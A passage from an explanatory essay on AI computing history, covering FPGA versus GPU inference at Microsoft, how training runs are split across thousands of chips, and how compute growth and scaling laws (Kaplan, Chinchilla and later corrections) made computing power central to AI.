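Those gains are relative to CPUs. Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2018) compared Brainwave with GPUs in *A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI*. The first three rows below compare a Stratix 10 with Nvidia's Titan Xp, and the last compares an older FPGA, the Arria 10, with Nvidia's P40. All the times are for one request.

| Network | FPGA | GPU | FPGA's lead |
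|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 2,816 units, 750 steps | 1.99 ms | 178.6 ms | 90 times |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, 1,500 steps | 3.79 ms | 59.5 ms | 16 times |
| Recurrent, 256 units, 150 steps | 0.43 ms | 1.99 ms | 4.7 times |
| Convolutional, one image | 1.8 ms | 2.17 ms | 1.2 times |

The largest recurrent network's weights, about 48 million of them, nearly filled the FPGA. Smaller networks left most of the multipliers idle. On the 256-unit network, the FPGA reached less than 1% of its peak speed.

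The 90-fold lead is the product of two factors. The FPGA's peak speed was four times the GPU's, and it used 75% of that peak while the GPU used 3.3% of its own, a further factor of 23. Fowers and colleagues stress the second factor, but the number format contributed to both. The Titan Xp worked with 32-bit weights, so it had to move more than ten times as much data. The GPU's times also came from a published benchmark rather than the team's own tests, and the comparison left out the V100, which Nvidia had announced the year before.

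The image test was fairer because the P40 used 8-bit integers, and the FPGA was only slightly ahead. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the image, so even a single request gives a GPU plenty of work per weight. When the P40 processed 16 images at a time, it handled 2,270 per second, four times as many as the FPGA, although each batch took 7 milliseconds.

Fowers and colleagues wrote that only one of Brainwave's techniques depended on rewiring the FPGA, and that a fixed chip could use the others at a higher clock speed. That technique was adjusting the processor, including its number format, to suit a particular kind of network. Burger's case for FPGAs rested on this flexibility. The designers of a fixed chip have to choose its formats and operations in advance, whereas Microsoft could add a new research idea to its hardware within a few weeks.

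### Why researchers did not train on FPGAs

Answering single requests quickly is of little use in training, where all the examples are available beforehand and only the total time matters. Training can use large batches, which suit GPUs, and FPGAs had much lower peak speeds in the number formats it requires. A Stratix 10 FPGA could do up to 90 trillion operations per second in Microsoft's shortest format, but that format's two-bit fractions are far too coarse for training. Chung and colleagues put its peak with 16-bit integers at 11.5 trillion. The V100 GPU had a peak of 125 trillion with 16-bit floating-point numbers.

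Memory was another obstacle. Training has to store every layer's inputs as well as the weights. As 16-bit numbers, AlexNet's 60 million weights alone would take up 120 MB, four times the Stratix 10's on-chip memory. An FPGA can use external memory too, but then it loses its main advantage.

The tools were also slow and unfamiliar. *Deep Learning on FPGAs* (Lacey, Taylor and Areibi, 2016) reports that FPGA compilers took from tens of minutes to hours for a program that a GPU's compiler could process in seconds or less. The delay was especially a problem for deep learning researchers, who kept changing their designs. Few of them had the knowledge of circuits that FPGA languages required, and Lacey and colleagues knew of no deep learning software that explicitly supported FPGAs. Most published FPGA projects covered only the forward pass.

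A processor like Brainwave's avoids the long wait, because a new network needs only a new program. But it also removes much of the reason for using an FPGA, since a fixed chip can do the same work faster and in less space if the circuits rarely change.

Lacey and colleagues were still optimistic. They expected new tools to let ordinary programmers use FPGAs, and they hoped that rewiring the chips would let researchers try networks that ran badly on GPUs, which would have been a way out of Hooker's hardware lottery. They also expected lower power bills. In the best result they cite, a Microsoft FPGA classified 134 images per second at 25 watts, while GPUs classified 500 to 824 at 235 watts. The FPGA did 1.5 to 2.5 times as much work per watt, but matching one GPU's speed would have taken four to six FPGAs.

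### Bing's move to GPUs

In 2019 Bing adopted transformers, which process all the words of a text together. A chip handling a single 100-word request therefore uses each weight about 100 times, much as it would with a batch of requests. Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* gives this parallelism as the reason GPUs were a natural fit. Bing's first transformer was a smaller version of Google's BERT and took 77 milliseconds per input on 20 CPU cores. After Microsoft and Nvidia rewrote the software, a GPU with tensor cores processed 64 inputs together in 6 milliseconds, about 800 times the CPU's rate. That was less time than TP1 had needed for a single request on CPUs, so batching no longer made answers unacceptably slow. Bing used more than 2,000 virtual machines with GPUs to run the network over a million times per second.

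Microsoft did not publish a comparison with Brainwave, so its reasons for choosing GPUs over its own FPGAs must partly be inferred. Model size was probably a factor, as well as parallelism. Some transformers already had billions of parameters, and at 49 million weights per chip, one billion would fill about 20 FPGAs. Bing was still running transformers on Nvidia GPUs in 2021, according to Microsoft Bing's *Bing delivers more contextualized search using quantized transformer inference on NVIDIA GPUs*.

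Since then Microsoft has developed its own fixed chips, called Maia. It announced the first in 2023 and began using the second, Maia 200, in January 2026 to supplement chips from Nvidia and AMD, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Maia 200 uses two ideas central to Brainwave, short number formats and weights kept close to the arithmetic units, though other AI chips use them too. It has 272 MB of on-chip memory, nine times as much as the Stratix 10. It also has 216 GB of fast external memory and runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among other models, according to Microsoft's announcement, reprinted in E-ChannelNews' *Maia 200*. Microsoft presented a third generation, Maia 300, in October 2026. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia will become the main system for inference in Microsoft's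 own products, with deployments of several gigawatts from 2027.

### Where FPGAs are used now

Urías Jiménez (2025), a supporter of FPGAs, makes a narrower case for them in *Beyond the GPU* than Lacey and colleagues did nearly ten years earlier. He accepts that GPUs are generally the better choice for training and for large models, and recommends FPGAs for small networks that run near a camera or other sensor. One of his examples is a railway track inspection system that checks 60 images per second, each in under 17 milliseconds, and is 1.39 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. He also cites Brainwave's results in Bing, which were seven years old by then.

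Xu and colleagues describe a similar niche in data centres. The most powerful FPGAs often cost about as much as GPUs, so they make sense only for jobs that GPUs do badly, such as answering within a strictly predictable time or processing data inside a network card or storage drive. FPGAs are slower than GPUs at batch work and rarely worth buying for it. Transformers are harder to run on FPGAs because they need so much memory bandwidth, and complicated circuits can force the whole chip to run at a lower clock speed. The time it takes to revise a design is still one of the main drawbacks.

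## How did thousands of chips come to work on one model?

A single V100 GPU would need about 288 years to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021). Developers therefore had to split each training run across many chips, which had to exchange data constantly.

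### From arithmetic to communication

Coates and colleagues, who built the Stanford GPU cluster, calculated how long such an exchange of gradients takes. A network with 250 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 1 GB, or 8 gigabits. Sending gradients of that size takes 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), and about 0.14 seconds at 56 Gbit/s over InfiniBand, a fast network made for supercomputers. A GPU of the time needed only milliseconds to compute the gradient for one image.

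If a GPU needed 5 milliseconds per image and processed 100 images between exchanges, it would compute for half a second and then wait for the network. Waiting would take up 94% of the time with Ethernet and 22% with InfiniBand. A GPU ten times as fast would compute for 0.05 seconds, but the exchange over InfiniBand would still take 0.14 seconds. The faster GPU would therefore be idle 74% of the time, and training would run only 3.3 times faster.

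### Adding up the gradients

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, and each makes the same update to its weights, so the copies stay identical. For example, if two chips compute gradients of (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, −1) for the same three weights, both use the average, (1, 2, 1).

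One way to compute the average is to send all the gradients to a central machine, but that machine has to receive a full gradient from every chip. *Horovod* (2018) describes a software library for distributed training that instead uses ring-allreduce, a method Baidu had promoted the year before. With four chips in a ring, each chip cuts its gradient into four pieces. In each of three steps, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. Each chip then holds the finished sum for a different quarter of the gradient. In three more steps, the chips pass the finished quarters around the ring until every chip has all four.

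Each chip has sent six quarters of the gradient, or 1.5 times its size. With N chips, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which stays below 2 however large N is. But the number of steps, 2(N − 1), grows with N, and every step adds a short delay.

### ImageNet in an hour

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook showed in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017) that data parallelism could work efficiently across hundreds of GPUs. They trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet. Training took 29 hours on eight P100 GPUs and one hour on 256, so 32 times as many chips made it 29 times as fast, an efficiency of about 90%.

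The team's servers held eight GPUs each. The GPUs in a server added up their gradients first, and then the 32 servers combined their totals. The servers worked in pairs rather than in a ring, swapping halves of the gradient, then quarters with a more distant partner, and so on. This took 10 steps instead of 62 and was three times faster. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the servers could exchange its gradients while the GPUs worked on earlier layers. For the exchange to add no time, each server had to send about 200 MB during a backward pass of 0.12 seconds. That requires about 15 Gbit/s, including overheads, and the network could carry 50.

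Adapting the training process was harder than networking the GPUs. Each GPU still processed 32 images at a time, so adding GPUs increased the total batch from 256 to 8,192 images and cut the number of steps in 90 passes through the data from 450,000 to about 14,000. Goyal and colleagues compensated by making each step 32 times as large. Steps of that size did damage at the start of training, when the weights change quickly, so the team increased the step size gradually over the first five passes.

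| Batch | Step size | Error (first guess only) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 from the start | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | rising from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

The error rose with batches above 8,192 images, and training failed completely above about 65,000. Later that year, Akiba and Suzuki (*Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, 2017) changed several parts of the training method and cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and a batch of about 32,000. They called their accuracy of 74.9% comparable, but it was more than a percentage point below Facebook's.

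### The critical batch size

The gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient for all the data. Doubling a small batch removes so much noise that training needs only about half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, doubling the batch again hardly helps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with a formula. If B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size, then

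steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples processed = minimum examples × (1 + B / B_crit)

If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, the number of steps determines how long training takes. The total compute depends on how many examples the model processes.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
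| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size takes ten times as many chips and makes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in chips speeds up training by only a further factor of 1.8 and multiplies the total compute by 5.5.

The formula fitted most of the team's training runs well. The critical size ranged from 20 images for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers to more than 10 million observations for a program that played the video game Dota 2. It also grew during training, typically at least tenfold.

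Measuring the critical size directly takes many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating it with the noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. On their tasks, the estimate was accurate to within about a factor of ten.

The noise scale was a much worse guide to batch size for more recent language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the OLMo models at various points in their training and continued from each point with several batch sizes. They then looked for the largest batch that had done no harm after 2 billion more tokens. That size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gave similar curves.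 The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, even though "no harm" is a stricter test than the one McCandlish and colleagues used. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

The batch size therefore limits data parallelism. If every copy of the model processes at least one document per step, a batch of 4,096 documents can use at most 4,096 copies. To use more chips than that, developers have to split individual documents or the model itself across chips.

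### Why the transformer suited parallel chips

Before 2017, the recurrent networks used for language could do little of the work on a document in parallel. The result for word 500 depends on the result for word 499, so extra chips cannot calculate both at once. Larger batches help, but long texts take up so much memory that few fit into a batch.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which removed this dependency. In each layer, the attention step scores every position in the text against the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the numbers at those positions. Both the scoring and the averaging are matrix multiplications that cover all positions together. A recurrent layer takes 1,000 sequential steps to process 1,000 words, while a transformer layer takes the same small number of steps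 for a text of any length. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, but for ordinary sentences it was still less than a recurrent layer required.

During training, the program already has the whole text, so it can practise predicting every word at the same time. A mask hides the later words from each position so that the program can't use the answers to make its predictions. When a finished model writes, however, it has to produce each word before it can work on the next.

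The team trained both models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The standard model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days, with less compute than earlier systems used. On English-to-German translation, the larger model beat the best previous result by more than 2 points on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, even though some earlier systems combined several networks.

The match with parallel chips was deliberate. Vaswani and colleagues listed parallel computation among their three reasons for using attention.

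### Splitting the model

Transformers soon outgrew the memory of a single chip. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB at 16 bits each, but Nvidia's A100 GPU holds 80 GB. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes two ways to divide a model among chips, known together as model parallelism.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Suppose chip A stores half of a layer's weights and calculates an output of 3, while chip B stores the other half and calculates 5. If the next layer multiplies these outputs by 2 and 4 and adds the products, chip A can calculate 2 × 3 = 6 and chip B can calculate 4 × 5 = 20 without any communication. They only have to exchange numbers to add these products and get 26. A transformer layer split this way needs two such exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

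Pipeline parallelism gives each chip several whole layers. Each chip passes its results to the next, which moves much less data. But if the whole batch goes through together, only one chip works at a time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, a 2024 analysis, gives the idle share as 1 − 1/N for N chips, or 75% for four.

*GPipe* (2018) reduces the waste by splitting the batch into micro-batches, so that the first chip can start on one micro-batch while the second works on the previous one. With p chips and m micro-batches, each chip is idle for (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the total time. For four chips, that is 27% with 8 micro-batches and 4.5% with 64. Narayanan and colleagues cut idle time further by giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model, which requires more communication. A long pipeline still needs many micro-batches to keep its chips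 busy, and the critical batch size limits how many it can have.

Large training runs combine all three forms of parallelism. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism within each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. On 3,072 A100s, a trillion-parameter model ran at 502 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 52% of the theoretical peak, fast enough to train it in about three months. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism reduced the speed by up to half on the same hardware.

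### NVLink, racks and pods

That division of labour depends on the speed of the links. NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, is much faster than the network between servers, so it carries the frequent exchanges of tensor parallelism. In 2021 it typically joined eight GPUs, but in a GB200 NVL72 it joins all 72 GPUs in a rack, so the rack can hold and run a much larger model as one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists this rack and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, among the most common server configurations for Nvidia's chips.

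Links between racks have improved far less than the chips. In the Stanford cluster of 2013, four GPUs shared 56 Gbit/s. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has the equivalent of its own 400 Gbit/s port to the outside, about 29 times as much per GPU. Over the same period, the speed of a GPU rose from about 1 trillion FLOP/s to about 5,000 trillion. Part of that rise comes from using 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which also reduces the data to send, but the gap remains large.

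Google connects each TPU directly to its neighbours and calls a complete set a pod. A pod of TPU 8t chips has 9,600 of them. The links between chips matter so much for large models that the first US export controls on AI chips, in 2022, covered link speed as well as arithmetic speed.

### The largest sites

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says the site uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips. If each counts as about 2.5 H100s, the site has roughly 600,000 chips. In August 2024 the record was 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site, and the record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

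These figures are upper limits on what one training run could use at a site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and much of the work at any large site is inference or small experiments. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

### Training across distant sites

A training run at a single site needs an enormous local supply of electricity, so developers have an incentive to spread the run over several sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested data parallelism on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

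The same article describes a much larger hypothetical case, in which 23 sites along 4,800 km of optical fibre in the eastern United States would together draw 10 gigawatts and train a 72-trillion-parameter model in 100 days. Epoch AI assumes a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. With a capacity of 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites, a full exchange of gradients would take about 0.22 seconds and add less than 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centres.

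On these numbers, distance is not a serious obstacle for a company that can lay its own fibre. The critical batch size is the weakest assumption, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from far smaller training runs. If the true value were ten times lower, each step would last about half a second, and the exchange would take nearly half as long as the computation. Linking distant sites also has practical drawbacks, such as extra points of failure and the need for permits in many states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them.

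Without dedicated fibre, the sites have to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 100. The sites then average the total change in their weights and continue from the result. This cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, but the training is no longer equivalent to a normal run, because the copies diverge between exchanges.

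The original DiLoCo also made every site wait for the slowest. At large scale, failures make such waits routine. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each group of chips carry on alone, while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They simulated the share of chip time that would go into useful training:

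| | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronised, drops the affected group after a pause | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Eight independent groups | 98% | 88% | 80% |

The team trained real models but simulated the failures and chip counts. With eight groups, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, compared with 69.7% for synchronised training. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have.

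These models are tiny by current standards, and the paper compares quality only up to 9 billion parameters. Quality may also suffer as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which going from one group to eight hurt quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, the same result would take six times as much compute. The newer method merges the copies differently, so it may lose less, but differences of a few tenths of a point between runs could hide a small loss.

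Training over the public internet, on computers with many different owners, is much further behind. At a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second, ordinary data parallelism would take some 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Methods like DiLoCo make smaller runs practical. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, alternated between 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of communication. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, is easier to distribute because most of the work is generating the attempts, which each machine can do alone.

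As of December 2025, the largest such projects had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leaders, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade. It thinks engineers can overcome the slow connections, but that volunteers and small companies will struggle to assemble enough chips.

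## Why did computing power become central to AI?

By Epoch AI's estimates, training AlexNet in 2012 took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, about a billion times as many. Faster chips explain only part of this increase. Developers also used far more chips and ran them for longer, at rapidly rising cost. They were willing to pay largely because experiments from 2020 onwards showed that more compute would improve a language model by a predictable amount.

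### A billionfold increase

Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models show how fast the growth was:

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| The original transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
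| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Sevilla and colleagues found that growth in training compute accelerated around 2010, from about 1.5 times a year (doubling every 17 to 29 months) to about 4.3 times a year (doubling every 4 to 9 months). Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown five times a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

Estimates of how fast training compute has grown depend on which models an analyst counts. In 2018 OpenAI researchers estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from only 15 systems. A later analysis added seven models and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 seemed to have needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much, so a single uncertain estimate had changed the conclusion. Sevilla and colleagues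 found a doubling time of about ten months for the very large models that companies began to train in late 2015, but they had only 16 of these and thought the slower rate might be noise. The broad trend is more secure, with Epoch AI's estimates for all notable models since 2010 showing growth of between 4 and 5 times a year.

### More money, more chips, longer runs

The compute a developer can buy is the money it spends multiplied by the compute it gets per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these imply that compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled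 as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports slower growth in costs, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. On either estimate, spending grew much faster than performance per dollar.

Epoch AI also divided the growth since 2018 by what the developers did with the chips, using the ten models with the most training compute at any time:

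| Source of growth | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers do not publish all three numbers for every model. In the few models with data, the share of the chips' peak speed that was used grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, so better use of the hardware contributed little.

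Chip speed grew 1.41 times a year, which alone would have doubled training compute every two years, about the same pace as before 2010. The extra growth came from chip time (the number of chips multiplied by the length of the training run), which grew 2.6 times a year. Developers needed a reason to expect that paying for more chip time would be worthwhile.

### A predictable return

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model always gave the right token a probability of 10%, the loss would be 2.30. At 20% it would be 1.61, so a lower loss means better predictions.

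Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and some of these lines held over more than seven orders of magnitude. If the model had enough data, doubling its parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times as much compute, used in the best way, cut it by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered much less, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

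The gains were small for the compute they required, but developers could now estimate them in advance. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to this predictability, since developers can use a series of models trained with little compute to predict the loss of one trained with much more. Krizhevsky found AlexNet's settings by trial and error, which is not possible for a developer that can afford only one very large run. Four months after the study by Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2.

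Researchers have since found similar laws outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes models trained on simulated and recorded particle collisions. The researchers fitted a formula to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The formula predicted the loss of all five to within 1%.

### Larger models or more text?

Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model (N) and more training tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Large models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving. Under their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

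Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They described the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

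L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^a is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the additional loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, the formula is

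L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For a fixed amount of compute C, doubling the model size N halves the amount of training data D. The best model size is the one at which the gain from making the model slightly larger would equal the loss from having less data. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the best N and the best D grow at almost the same rate, N as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. The table starts from a tenth of Gopher's compute.

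| Compute (FLOP) | Best N | Best D | Loss above E | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²² | 22 billion | 0.43 trillion | 0.237 | 2.054 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher) | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5.76 × 10²⁴ | 235 billion | 4.1 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |

Ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.3 times as large and 3.1 times as much text. Each tenfold increase removes a third of the avoidable loss, but total loss falls by only 4% with the first increase and 2.7% with the second.

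Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took much less compute to run. Because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include some of the test material, but the researchers thought this mattered less for exam questions than for tests of text prediction.

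The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss was little more than 1% lower, but the model scored more than seven points higher on the exam, which helps explain why developers paid so much for small reductions in loss. By the same formula, a run with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

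### Where the first scaling laws went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had used an unsuitable schedule for the step size, which developers usually reduce during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the original result, then corrected the method one step at a time. The best model size grows as C raised to the exponent in the table. Kaplan's team had measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size.

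| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in the original study | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also reduce the step size to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and step size for each model instead | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the network's final results into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models in the experiment but by about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's team used 1.57 billion tokens for the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the step size gradually rises, whatever the size of the model. For some small models, this was longer than the best training run would have been in total. These models had to train for too long, so the best amount of data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it really did. The fixed batch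 size also left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

The schedule that Hoffmann's team had blamed made little difference. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, agreed, but attributed most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They took Hoffmann's formula, left out the vocabulary tables, simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the tables. Porian and colleagues explain the individual causes better because they changed the training itself, but both studies support Hoffmann's advice over Kaplan's.

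Hoffmann's own formula also needed correcting. His team had estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, but the third, the published formula, implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the position and colour of the dots in a figure, refitted the formula and got about 20. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because the program averaged the errors instead of adding them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper had made the predictions even less accurate.

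The same fault had produced an implausibly narrow range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check on another figure and found that the range should have been more than forty times wider. The paper's central estimate was 0.50, so the advice to increase parameters and data together still holds.

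### Small models with a lot of data

The rule of twenty tokens per parameter minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. A developer that expects many users also has to consider inference, which takes less computation with a smaller model. Llama 2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. This works out at 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. According to the formula, the best model size for the same compute would have been about 27 billion parameters, with a predicted loss of 2.04 instead of 2.06. The smaller model has a slightly higher predicted loss but needs only about a quarter as much computation to generate each token. Meta used different data, so the predicted losses are only a rough guide to the size of the trade-off.

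The formula is also least reliable for models like this. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula's predictions were off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance, which is more than the gain from ten times as much compute in the table above. The formula treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but the measurements showed that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. To correct this, the paper raises the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power before adding E.

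On the team's own set of models, this cut the average error for the largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but there were only three such runs. On another set, with seven such runs, the error fell from 2.5% to 2.3%. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas' values for the best number of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100, and the measurements were closer to the new formula. A developer planning a very large run therefore can't rely on the figure of 20 tokens per parameter without new experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that scaling laws appear even in models with a few million parameters if researchers tune them carefully, but warns that predictions from such small models need care.

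### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made a broader case for compute in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that AI researchers kept making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. As computation became cheaper, general methods that could use more of it overtook them. He named two such methods, search and learning. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

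AlexNet fits his account well because it learned its visual features, while the designers of rival systems had chosen theirs by hand. The scaling laws quantified the argument, at least for learning. But there are good reasons not to read the essay as a claim that compute alone is enough.

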